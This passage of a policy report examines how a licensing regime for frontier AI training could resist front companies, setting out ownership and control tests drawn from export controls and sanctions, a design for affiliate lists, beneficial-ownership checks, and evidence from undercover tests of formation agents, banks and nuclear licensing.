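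Sophgo was a real chip designer with an ordinary reason to order chips, so TSMC would have found nothing wrong by confirming that it existed and had a business. An outside laboratory raised the suspicion after examining the finished product. Probably no one could examine a finished AI model and tell which data centre had trained it, or under whose licence.

The following January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a rule that tightened the checks on foundries' customers. American export controls apply to chips above a performance threshold, and foundries had relied partly on designers' own statements about performance. They also had a warning sign to look for, a chip that combined high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors (tiny switches).

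The agency found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance threshold. A designer could also order a chip just below that count and have a packaging company, which turns bare chips into finished components, build it into a more powerful one. The foundry's contract might not let it examine the design file, and even with the file it might struggle to judge the chip's performance. A cloud company that normally can't see its customers' code is in a similar position.

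The rule presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted, so a foundry needs a licence to export them anywhere in the world unless it can rely on a company that the government has accepted. The rule named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Amazon, and 24 packaging companies whose statements of transistor counts a foundry could accept.

A designer not on the approved list could still qualify temporarily as an "authorised" designer. It had to have its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed country, and no ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed place. It also had to supply information for the foundry to report to the agency every quarter, including what the foundry had sold it and how much. After 13 April 2026, it would also need to have applied for full approval, and would lose the temporary status 180 days after applying.

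The foundry has to complete a KYC form on each authorised designer, stating whether the company is legitimate and whether any party appears on the government's restricted-party list. Some questions cover circumstances like those in the smuggling cases, such as whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. If an answer raises a concern, the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

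Under these terms, a company headquartered in China, like Sophgo, could not become an authorised designer, but a front company in Taiwan with a concealed Chinese owner might, if the foundry believed what it said about its ownership. The form gives the foundry better questions to ask, but the customer still supplies much of the information.

Parts of the approach would suit a training licence. The agency relied on things the foundry and the packaging company could measure, such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. Cedar's equivalent is its record of chip-hours. Approved companies must also report material changes promptly, and a similar rule would help when a licence holder changes owners.

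The agency also looks at a company's history, including its past purchases of advanced chips and any doubts about its ownership. ALX would have had little history to show because it opened just after the controls began. But an honest new developer would have the same difficulty, so an authority that relied heavily on history would protect established companies.

### How far the comparison with training licences holds

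Birch would need fewer steps to use Alder as a front than a chip smuggler needs. It would still have to set up Alder, give it a believable business, lie about who the training was for, rent the machines and pay for them, but it would not need a freight forwarder, a warehouse or new labels. Much of the Gatekeeper evidence came from the handling of physical goods, and here the only thing to deliver would be a file.

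Training is risky for Birch because it takes weeks or months, and Cedar can cut off rented chips at any point. Super Micro's August audit came about three months after the alleged $510 million diversion, too late to stop it. If Cedar discovered Birch on day 60 of a 90-day run, Birch would still lose the last month of training, although it might already have copied a partly trained model.

Dummy servers would also be pointless, because Cedar already knows its own machines exist. Birch would instead have to fake a developer's operations, for example by renting an office with Alder's name on the door and hiring a few engineers who could talk sensibly about the project whenever someone from Cedar visited. Keeping this up for three months would be harder than preparing a warehouse for one inspection, but only if Cedar asked questions often and with little warning.

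Taken alone, the smaller smuggling cases seem to suggest that a frontier run is too large for a front company. More than 7,000 chips passed, or nearly passed, through Hao Global, about 4% of the 190,000 H100s that Alder's licensed run would need. Janford's 400 completed exports are a far smaller share. A training run also normally needs its chips working together, whereas smugglers can collect chips in small batches from different suppliers.

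The Super Micro case suggests that the size of an order is weaker protection against front companies than it seems. The Earthmade order worked out to about $280,000 per server. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy around 8,900 servers, or roughly 71,000 chips if each server held eight, as is common. Newer servers probably cost more, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, one alleged front was placing orders on the scale of a frontier training run. Its large orders led to audits, but they also made it a valuable customer, and the manufacturer kept selling to it.

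Nvidia has argued that smuggled chips are of limited use. Maruccia quotes a company spokesman as saying that data centres are too complex for smuggling to be easy, and that Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products. This is a sensible point about chips, though Nvidia has an interest in making it. It does not apply to training licences. If Birch borrowed a licence or obtained one by fraud, Cedar would supply a working data centre and the staff to maintain it, which are the hardest things for a smuggler to arrange.

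Birch would also need only one operator to accept Alder. After the $170 million Thai order failed, the same defendant allegedly tried to buy another 500 servers on behalf of a second Thai company. Birch could likewise take Alder to Cedar's competitors if Cedar refused, or set up a new company. One acceptance would be worth more to Birch than to a smuggler, who may need a supplier to approve order after order. But few operators have enough chips for a frontier run, and they would be much easier to coordinate than the more numerous chip sellers. If operators had to report refusals to the licensing authority, the second operator would know about the first one's doubts.

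These checks work only if the operator wants to know whether Alder is a real customer. In the Super Micro case, a board member allegedly helped organise the deception of the company's own compliance team. Cedar could have the same problem on a smaller scale if a sales manager stood to earn a large commission from Alder's booking and told Alder which answers would satisfy the checks. The people who decide whether Alder is a real customer should therefore not be paid for the sale, and they need the power to stop the run even when a senior colleague wants it to continue.

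## When a related company counts as the holder

Even an honest operator needs a rule for deciding which companies count as Alder. Suppose the booking comes from Alder Research, the sister company with the same owner and office, or from a joint venture that Alder and Birch own equally. Neither has Alder's company number. Alder Research may be the same business in every way that matters to a safety regulator, but the joint venture could give Birch access to compute under Alder's licence.

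Existing laws use three kinds of test. A majority-ownership test counts shares. A control test depends on who has the power to run the company, for example by choosing its directors. An ultimate-parent test depends on where the company at the top of the ownership chain has its headquarters. Most experience with these tests comes from sanctions and export controls, where governments use them to stop banned companies from buying through subsidiaries. A training licence would also need such a test, but to decide which related companies may share a permission.

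### The 50 percent rule and the Affiliates Rule

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American financial sanctions, keeps a list of people and companies whose property it has blocked. Americans generally may not deal with them. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests* (2014) extends the block to any entity in which blocked persons together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, even if that entity is not on the list.

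Until 2025, the Commerce Department applied a looser standard to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. A branch office in the same country counted as part of the listed company, but a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity did not. According to the Affiliates Rule (Federal Register, 2025), the department changed this because a listed company could set up a new foreign company to buy for it, and officials then had to issue another rule to list that company too.

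The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and used OFAC's ownership test. It extended the Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which companies on the list together own at least 50%, and to companies further down the ownership chain. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply.

The rule had been in force for six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own export controls on rare earth minerals. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule was due to return on that date unless the agency acted again. OFAC's rule remains in force during the suspension. The National Law Review expects the Bureau's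 rule to remain a bargaining tool in trade talks with China.

Such on-and-off rules would suit AI training badly. If a training licence used the Affiliates Rule's definition, a 90-day run that began on 1 December would come under a different ownership test on day 41. An authority could avoid this by keeping each run under the test in force on the day it starts.

### Working out who owns half

Suppose two firms on the Entity List own 30% and 20% of a developer. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the Affiliates Rule would cover the developer even if the two firms had never dealt with each other. If they owned 30% and 19%, it would not. A developer's status can change when one shareholder buys another 1%, or when the government lists an existing shareholder.

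The law must also specify how to count indirect stakes in a chain of companies. Suppose a listed firm owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a developer. Multiplying the stakes gives the listed firm an economic share of 25%, so the developer would not be restricted under a 50% test based on that figure. The American rules instead apply the test one tier at a time. The listed firm owns half of the holding company, so the holding company becomes restricted and its stake in the developer counts in full. That stake is 50%, so the developer becomes restricted too. OFAC gives the same example. After two more 50% links, the listed firm's economic share would be about 6%, but the company at the bottom would still be restricted.

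Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* calls this a "light switch" rule, because each intermediate company counts in full or not at all. It is usually stricter than multiplying the stakes, but not always. Suppose a listed firm owns 30% of a developer directly and 40% of a holding company that owns another 50% of the developer. Multiplying gives the listed firm 30% + (40% × 50%) = 50%. Under the light-switch rule, the holding company is not restricted, so its stake is not counted and the total is 30%.

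A listed firm that owns 49% of a developer and appoints most of its board controls the company, but its stake is below 50% by either method. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports BIS's position that control alone does not bring a company under the rule, but that a large minority stake or an overlapping board is a warning sign that calls for more checks. OFAC also advises caution with such companies and may sanction them later. A separate prohibition applies if the seller has reason to know that the company is a front, shell or agent for a listed firm in an unauthorised deal.

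| A listed firm's stake in the developer | 50% test, tier by tier | 50% test, by multiplication | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, with another listed firm owning 20% | Restricted (50%) | Restricted (50%) | Depends on whether either firm, or the two acting together, can run the developer |
| 50% of a holding company that owns 50% | Restricted (50%) | Clear (25%) | Depends on who chooses the directors of both companies |
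| 30% directly, plus 40% of a holding company that owns 50% | Clear (30%) | Restricted (50%) | Depends on who controls the holding company |
| 49%, with the power to appoint most of the board | Clear (49%) | Clear (49%) | Restricted |

The tier-by-tier method is easier for an operator to apply. Cedar can stop following a branch of the ownership chart once it finds an intermediate company in which restricted owners have less than half. With multiplication, every small stake at every level could matter. But anyone who knows the tier-by-tier rule can avoid it by arranging to own 49%.

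### Unknown owners and American companies

Sellers often can't find out what percentage of a customer a listed firm owns. Under the Affiliates Rule, a seller that supplies a restricted company without a licence breaks the law even if it did not know who owned the customer, although its knowledge affects the penalty. If the seller knows that a listed firm owns part of a customer but can't establish how much, it must resolve the question, get a licence or find an exemption before going ahead (Red Flag 29 in the rule). If it applies for a licence, it must explain what it did to find the percentage and why it failed.

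ArentFox Schiff points out that the agency has not said how hard a seller must look for a listed owner when nothing suggests there is one, or how officials will decide an application if they can't work out the ownership percentages either.

Lawyers disagree on whether Red Flag 29 applies now. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that it does. This is probably mistaken, because the suspension covers the rule's changes to the part of the regulations that contains Red Flag 29. Sellers still have to act on the older warning signs.

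A version of Red Flag 29 would work for training licences. If Cedar knew that a banned company owned some unknown share of Alder, it would have to ask the licensing authority before starting the run. Making Cedar liable for owners it could not have discovered is harder to justify. AI developers raise money from investment funds, which may not name their own investors, so a cautious operator might turn away any customer with a complicated list of shareholders. The authority can demand documents as a condition of the licence, so it should work out Alder's ownership before issuing the licence and record the result, leaving Cedar to watch for changes.

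The Affiliates Rule also excludes American companies, including those that a listed firm owns outright, because export law does not cover domestic sales. A training licence could not have the same exclusion, because a banned company could then register a subsidiary in Delaware and rent machines from an American data centre. OFAC's guidance covers "any entity" and makes no exception for American ones.

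### Headquarters, control and the 25% line

For advanced AI chips, the United States has a test based on the location of a company's headquarters, not on a list of companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter needs a licence if the customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement dates from November 2023, but exporters had asked whether the agency was still enforcing it. The test covers a new subsidiary of such a parent from its first day, whereas the Affiliates Rule covers it only once one of its owners has been listed.

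The guidance does not define "ultimate parent" or "headquartered", and both terms are open to interpretation. If three Chinese companies each own a third of a developer in Singapore, the developer is entirely Chinese-owned but may have no single parent. A parent could also register a new head office abroad while its executives stay where they are. The November rule on remote access exempts companies with an American ultimate parent, so evaders have a reason to invent one, in addition to hiding a Chinese parent.

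Laws on beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control a company, commonly use a threshold of 25%. Britain's register covers people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, can appoint most of its board, or otherwise have significant influence or control. The threshold can be low because crossing it only requires the company to disclose a name.

A register of this kind is a poor source for a 50% calculation. Suppose two listed firms with different owners hold 30% and 20% of a developer. If the 20% stake carries no special powers, the register would name only the owner of the firm with 30%. Cedar would then count 30% and clear a developer that is half owned by listed firms. To avoid this, Cedar would have to ask about shareholdings too small to appear in the register.

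California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety and transparency at frontier AI developers, defines affiliates by control, without setting an ownership percentage. A developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, the companies it controls, and any others under the same control, whether directly or through intermediaries. The law's heavier duties apply to a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a large group can't escape them by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. A licensing law would need to add up computation across affiliates too. Otherwise, a group could split its training among five subsidiaries and keep each of them below the threshold.

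A supplier can also put an ownership test in its terms of service. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are controlled, through their owners, from places where it does not offer its products, such as China, regardless of where the companies operate. The bar includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those places. OFAC's threshold is 50% *or more*, so a 50-50 joint venture would meet OFAC's test but not Anthropic's numerical one. Anthropic would have to decide whether a half share amounted to control. Cedar could adopt a similar term without waiting for a licensing law, and could add a control test to cover the 49% shareholder.

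### One definition can't do both jobs

All of these tests extend a restriction or a duty to more companies. A training licence would also need a test of which companies may share the permission, and that test should not use the same definition. If it did, and the authority lowered the ownership threshold from 50% to 25% to cover more companies with banned owners, the change would also let Alder share its licence with any company in which it held a quarter of the shares.

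Under a rule of 50% or more, the joint venture that Alder and Birch each half own is an affiliate of both. If Alder's affiliates can use Alder's licence, Birch gets access to a licensed training run by putting up half the money. The Commerce Department also had difficulty with joint ventures. When the Affiliates Rule began, the department temporarily let exporters keep supplying certain joint ventures between listed firms and American or allied partners.

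Birch could keep control of a company while owning less than half of it. It could set up a company called Birch Training, sell 51% of it to Alder for a token price and keep the right to buy the shares back in four months. Birch would own 49% and choose the board. On paper, Birch Training would be Alder's subsidiary throughout a 90-day run.

A better approach would use a different test for each purpose. A banned company should disqualify a developer if it has *either* half of the developer's shares *or* the power to run the developer. A related company should be able to share Alder's licence only if Alder, or the owner they have in common, has *both* a majority of the related company's shares *and* the power to run it. The joint venture and Birch Training would then each need their own licence, and Alder Research would be eligible to share Alder's.

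It also makes sense to add owners' stakes together when deciding whether a ban covers a company, but not when deciding whether a permission does. If two banned firms own 30% and 20% of a developer, both might get its model. The same stakes held by two licence holders would not make the developer safe, because both owners might lack any say over its safety procedures.

The direction of ownership matters too. The Affiliates Rule covers companies that a listed company owns, but only advises caution about a listed company's parent. Likewise, a licence should not automatically extend to the holder's parent. If Alder's parent could use Alder's licence, anyone could get a licence by buying Alder, unless the authority had to approve the sale.

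### Three ways to write the licence

The simplest design would license one named company and nobody else. American chip controls have included a permission of this kind, which let an exporter of some chips notify the government and proceed without a full licence if officials did not object. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) explains that an approval covered only the exporter who had applied, and that several exporters would probably file for the same product.

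Cedar could check a named-entity licence by comparing company numbers. But this would burden honest groups, which often employ their engineers in one company and sign their cloud contracts through another. They would have to apply twice or move everyone into the licensed company. Some would probably put the licensed company's name on the contract and let the sister company do the work, and Cedar would get used to ignoring the mismatch it should be looking for. A named-entity licence also doesn't keep out a banned parent, since the named company may belong to one.

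At the other extreme, a licence could cover Alder's whole group. This would suit a large developer that often reorganises, because it could change which company runs the job without any paperwork. But Cedar would have to work out who belonged to the group on the day of the booking, and Alder could add members without asking the authority. Birch Training would join the group as soon as Alder bought its 51%, unless the law also had a control test that Cedar could apply. Cedar could not easily judge control, because the buy-back right would be in a private contract between Alder and Birch.

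A list of approved affiliates avoids most of these problems. Alder would name each related company that might take part in the run, and state who owns it and who appoints its directors. The authority would examine any outside shareholders and attach the approved company numbers to the licence. Cedar would still only have to compare numbers. Alder Research would be on the list, but the joint venture would not be unless the authority had also examined Birch.

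The main objection is delay, because a developer that reorganised mid-project might have to wait for approval while rented chips stood idle. The authority could reduce the delay by promising quick decisions on subsidiaries that the holder owns outright, since they have no outside shareholders to investigate. The Affiliates Rule handles the reverse situation case by case, letting a restricted affiliate ask a committee of officials to exempt it. The agency expected about 30 such requests a year under the Entity List. Far fewer companies do frontier training than deal with firms on that list, so an authority should be able to consider affiliates one by one.

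The companies on the list would have to share one allowance. If Alder's licence permits 5×10^26 FLOP, adding Alder Research to the list should not raise the total to 10^27.

### Mergers, sales and spin-offs

A list of affiliates becomes outdated when somebody buys one of them. Somebody may also buy the holder without changing the name on the licence. The US Atomic Energy Act deals with this for nuclear licences by forbidding any direct or indirect transfer of control over a licence without the regulator's written consent.

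A training licence should have the same condition. Alder would have to tell the authority before the sale closed, and the licence would be suspended automatically if the sale went ahead without approval. The condition should apply to a change in either majority ownership or control. Otherwise, Birch could avoid it by buying 49% of Alder along with the right to appoint its board. Smaller investments, perhaps from 25% upwards, would need only a notice, because developers raise money often and reviewing every funding round in full would be slow and mostly pointless.

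Cedar also needs to hear about the sale. The National Law Review advises exporters to check their contracts for requirements to give notice of a change of control and the right to hold or cancel shipments. Cedar's equivalent would be a contractual right to pause the run until the authority confirmed that the licence was still valid.

Sales that close in the middle of a training run are the difficult case. Regulators usually give existing businesses time to adjust. The May guidance on chip exports let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had, and the November rule on remote access gave data centres already serving restricted companies 90 days to get a licence. A developer can complete an entire frontier training run in 90 days, so a grace period for training should last only days. During that time, the job should be paused and a copy of the partly trained model kept,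 so that an honest buyer could resume without losing the work. Alternatively, Alder's existing managers could finish the run on condition that the buyer had no access to the weights until the authority approved the sale.

If Alder merges into another company and ceases to exist, that company should apply for its own licence before the merger. British lorry companies already have to do this when their company number changes. The authority could reuse its earlier findings about the engineers and safety procedures and concentrate on the new owners. If Birch buys only Alder's engineering team and its contract with Cedar, the licence should stay with Alder and lapse if Alder no longer has the staff to do what it promised in its application.

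If Alder Research becomes independent, Alder should keep the group's unused allowance unless the authority agrees to divide it. Suppose the group has used 2×10^26 of its 5×10^26 FLOP by then. If both companies could claim the remaining 3×10^26, total use could reach 8×10^26. Alder Research should come off the list on the day it leaves the group. Its engineers may still have working passwords for Alder's account at Cedar, so Cedar should close their access the same day.

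## Finding the people behind a company

Whichever ownership test the law adopts, someone has to find out who owns Alder, and at first the only source is Alder itself. A beneficial-ownership check identifies the people who own or control a company. Banks routinely run these checks on business customers. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to have much of the paperwork ready, because their banks will already have asked for it.

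Researchers and government investigators have tested checks of this kind by posing as customers. They did not test anyone who licenses AI developers, so applying their results to Alder takes some inference.

### From the declaration to the money

Suppose Alder applies for its licence and the authority must find out who is behind it. The steps below follow banking practice. Alder's owners are imaginary.

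Alder first declares that its founder owns 60% of the shares and that an investment company, Elm Holdings, owns the other 40%. For each person behind a cloud customer, Egan and Heim would ask for a full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. The authority should also ask who can appoint Alder's directors and whether anyone has an option to buy shares later.

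An official then searches the company register in Alder's home country. The search should confirm that Alder exists, when it was formed, who its directors are and whether it has filed accounts. Many registers list only legal owners, the people or companies whose names are on the shares. The search can therefore confirm that Elm holds 40% of Alder without revealing who owns Elm.

To find out, the official repeats the search for Elm, then for Elm's owner, and so on up each branch until it ends in a person. Elm's only shareholder is a law firm, which holds the shares for a retired businessman. ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), a column by Andres Knobel of the campaign group Tax Justice Network, describes how owners make tracing harder. They stack up offshore companies and trusts, use companies to set up other companies, and appoint companies as directors.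 Two companies can even own each other, so the search could loop between them without reaching a person.

The next step is to check that the businessman exists and is who he claims to be. A certified copy of his passport and proof of his address used to be reasonable evidence. Knobel warns that AI can now produce false identities with passport images, and suggests that people prove their identity in person, for example at a police station or a bank. Appearing in person would be a nuisance for millions of small companies, but a minor one for the few that apply to train frontier models.

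The official also looks for evidence that Alder does real work, such as staff, premises and past projects, and asks where its money comes from. Elm's bank statements show that it bought its Alder shares with a loan from Birch's parent company, and the loan agreement lets the lender take the shares as repayment. The earlier documents were accurate, but none mentioned Birch. Egan and Heim would treat unclear funding as a high-risk feature, and a customer might have to explain it or lose access to computing capacity.

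Birch could have hidden this better by giving the businessman the money several years earlier. The official would then have to find out how a retired man came to have enough to buy 40% of an AI company, which is harder to establish from bank statements.

Finally, the authority has to keep the answers current. Knobel recommends repeating the identity check whenever a company changes hands. In Alder's case, the authority would also repeat it for Elm just before the training run.

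### Nominees, trusts and governments

Sometimes the official reaches the top of the chain and learns little. The law firm that holds Elm's shares is a nominee, meaning it holds them on someone else's behalf. People can also serve as nominee directors. Nominees have lawful uses, and agents that set up companies sell nominee services as a routine extra.

A New Zealand case shows how little a nominee may know. In December 2009, a search of a plane in Bangkok found North Korean arms bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and there was no information about who controlled the company. Findley, Nielson and Sharman recount in their book on shell companies that a New Zealand court convicted Lu Zhang, the director named in the company's papers, on 74 counts of giving a false address. The court quickly released her once it was clear she knew of no other crimes. An official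 checking the company could have met her and confirmed her identity without learning who was sending the weapons.

The authority should therefore ask for the agreement between the nominee and the person giving the instructions, and then question that person. There may be a second, secret agreement, so it also helps to check who pays the nominee's fees.

Trusts raise a different problem. In a trust, a trustee legally owns property and manages it for other people, the beneficiaries. If the trustee can decide how much each beneficiary gets, nobody has a fixed share to compare with a 25% or 50% threshold. A list of beneficiaries also leaves out anyone who can dismiss the trustee, and that person may have the most power. The authority would need to read the trust deed.

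Some AI developers openly use trusts for good reasons. Anthropic has one whose members have no financial stake in the company but choose some of its directors. Officials would miss it if they searched only for large shareholders, and would waste time on it if they treated every trust as suspicious.

If a government's investment fund owned Elm, tracing the ownership would lead to a ministry rather than a person. Banks that can't identify a human owner commonly record a senior manager instead. Naming the fund's manager would be accurate, but the authority would also need to know whether the government could direct Alder's training, place its own people in the team or obtain the weights. The investment agreement would set out those rights. Pension funds and companies with thousands of small shareholders also have no individual owner worth finding, and for these the official can usually stop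 after identifying who votes the shares.

### What the registers hold

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to give their authorities accurate and timely information about who owns companies. Since a 2022 revision, its standard has called for a register held by a public body or an equally effective alternative. The register does not have to be public, and each country writes its own law.

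The United States has moved away from a general register. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury's financial-crime agency. Reporting began in January 2024, but in March 2025 the agency exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, and they can leave out American owners. Egan and Heim had counted on this reporting to help expose shell companies. If Alder or Elm is a Delaware company, Cedar and the authority will find no federal record of its owners.

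The European Union tightened its rules with an anti-money-laundering package adopted in 2024, most of which applies from July 2027. The package sets common rules on identifying owners, requires the bodies that run registers to check what companies submit, and creates an EU supervisory authority. The EU's top court ended general public access to ownership registers in 2022 on privacy grounds, so the new rules open them to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating financial crime.

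Britain's company register is public, but for years nobody checked what companies entered in it. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) mentions an owner called Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and another called Mr XXXXXX. Since November 2025, new directors and owners have had to verify their identities, and existing ones had about a year to do the same. This should remove obviously fake names. It would not expose Elm's businessman, who could easily prove his identity, because the check doesn't establish whether he is the real owner.

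Knobel reports that the 2025 edition of his organisation's index, which monitors more than 140 jurisdictions, found public registers in only a few countries. A licensing authority should therefore require the applicant to supply its full ownership chart, with documents for every layer, and use registers to check for contradictions. If Elm's home country keeps its register closed, Elm can request its own entry and give it to the authority. An investor that refuses to do this should not be allowed to invest in a licensed developer.

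### Asking for an anonymous company

Company-formation agents file the paperwork that creates a company, so they are often the only people who can ask who it is for. The main test of these agents is an experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, described in *Global Shell Games*. The researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant said he wanted to form a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and what identity documents he would need.

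The researchers varied the consultants and assigned the versions to agents at random, so that differences in the replies would be due to the emails. The ordinary consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. The one who showed signs of corruption came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement. The one who showed signs of terrorist financing was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In other versions, the consultant mentioned the international rule on identification, mentioned the penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

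An agent complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo identity document, and partly if it asked for weaker identification. An agent that offered a company without asking for any identity document did not comply. Two people coded each reply separately. The researchers never bought a company, so the results record what agents said they would require.

In 22% of all replies, the firm asked for no identity document, and 48% of replies fell short of the full standard. The researchers ran the American part of the experiment separately, and the international part included only 63 American firms.

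| Customer's email | Emails sent | No document needed | Weaker identification | Certified document | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Mentioned the rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentioned penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offered to pay extra | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
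| Signs of corruption | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

International guidance tells agents to check risky customers more closely, but there is little sign that they did. Agents were as likely to offer an anonymous company to the customer with signs of corruption as to the Swede. They were less likely to tell him that he needed certified documents, but mostly because fewer of them replied. Among those that replied, about a third asked for certified documents in both cases. Agents were more careful with the customer who showed signs of links to terrorism, mainly by not answering.

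When agents did not reply, it was mostly for reasons other than suspicion of the customer. The researchers wrote to these agents again under a new name, asking only whether they were still in business, and more than 90% ignored that email too.

The effect of offering extra money is harder to interpret than the researchers suggest. Fewer agents asked for certified documents when the customer offered to pay extra, and the researchers conclude from this that a significant proportion of agents can be bribed. But most of that drop was matched by a rise in unanswered emails, which looks more like wariness than corruption. Fewer agents also offered a company with no documents, although that drop was small enough to be chance.

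Agents in tax havens were the least likely to offer an anonymous company. A customer would have to approach about 25 of them, on average, to get one offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and about eight in rich ones. In the American part of the experiment, 77% of emails got no reply, but 41.5% of the replies asked for no identification. Only ten of the 1,722 American firms asked for certified documents. Agents in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the most willing to supply untraceable companies.

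A country's reputation is therefore a poor guide for the licensing authority. At least when the experiment took place, Elm's paperwork would have needed closer checking if it came from Delaware than if it came from the Cayman Islands.

Reminding agents of the rule made no real difference, so ignorance was not the problem. When the email mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the national tax agency, American agents' offers of anonymous companies fell from 11.1% of emails to 7.6%, largely because fewer agents replied. Banking history also suggests that a credible enforcer matters. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

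Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails, after a decade in which many countries had passed stricter laws. The share of emails that led to an offer of an anonymous company rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a request for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The list of agents had changed, so it's unclear whether standards fell, but there is no evidence that they improved.

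They also compared the first round's results with a database of each country's laws in 2010. They call the relationship between stricter laws and more compliant agents relatively strong, but differences in the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance. An authority that accepted Elm because its home country had good laws would be relying on the weaker evidence.

### Asking banks for an account

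Banks are bigger than formation agents and more closely supervised, so we would expect them to do better. The same researchers tested them in a later experiment, this time with real companies. For *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) set up twelve companies and emailed about 12,000 banks and other financial firms, at least one in every country, to ask for a business account. They varied where the company came from and how the email was worded, so that some customers appeared far riskier than others. They also varied the company's stated turnover from $500,000 to $30 million.

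*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks barely distinguished, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies in how often they replied, whether they offered an account and whether they properly identified the owners. The amount of money on offer made no difference either, which counts against the idea that banks knowingly took risks for profit. Scholars whom the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected banks to distinguish more between the companies.

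The researchers' preferred explanation is that large organisations work from scripts. A junior employee receives an enquiry, sends the standard reply and asks for the standard documents, whoever the customer is. A former president of FATF similarly complained that most banks and their supervisors "take a basic tick-box approach". However, the experiment covered only an exchange of emails, which is the start of opening an account, and some of these banks might have looked harder before any money moved.

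Cedar could easily fall into the same habit. It has thousands of customers, and its staff would check Alder with the form they use for everyone else. Cedar should have a small team that does nothing but check customers above the training threshold, and let that team ask questions that are not on the form. A licensing authority would have few enough applicants to work this way from the start.

### Sham companies and radioactive materials

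GAO's undercover tests more closely resemble training licensing, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or a state that issues licences in its place, had to decide whether to license a company it did not know. GAO's agents tried to get radioactive material that could be used in a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter the material.

| Test | What GAO set up | Result of applying for a licence | What GAO did next |
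|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Sham companies with no real premises | One got a genuine licence from the NRC | Altered the licence and got sellers to agree to supply a dangerous quantity |
| 2016 | Three sham companies, each with a rented empty space | Site visits stopped two; one got a genuine licence | Altered the licence and again got sellers to agree |
| 2022 | Five shell companies with websites but no premises | Did not apply | Forged licences, then bought material from two American sellers |

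After the first test, an independent panel examined what had gone wrong. It found that GAO's team had known every step the NRC would take because the NRC had published them, and it advised the agency to review what it made public, according to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008). The alleged fronts in the Super Micro case also prepared for inspections whose form they could predict. Honest applicants still need to know what is expected of them, so a training authority could publish the facts that Alder must prove but keep secret which records it will compare and whom it will call.

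By 2016, the NRC was directing officials to visit unknown applicants and ask about their business, facility, safety operations and staff. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes how its investigators rented vacant space for three companies without trying to make it look like a working business. In two cases, the official's scrutiny during the visit led to a refusal. In the third, the official accepted the company's assurances, which Exchange Monitor reports included promises to build the facilities, write the safety procedures and hire qualified staff after getting the licence.

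The two refusals are encouraging, but GAO had made the officials' job easy. A front with furniture and a few well-briefed employees would have been a more realistic test and might have fooled the officials more often. The successful application is more worrying because the visit did not stop it even though the room was empty. A visit is useful only if the official has the time and the authority to refuse when the answers are poor.

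The NRC's guidance now requires in-person visits to all unknown applicants, with questions about whether they can keep the material secure. In 2024, GAO accepted this as an adequate response to its recommendation on visits.

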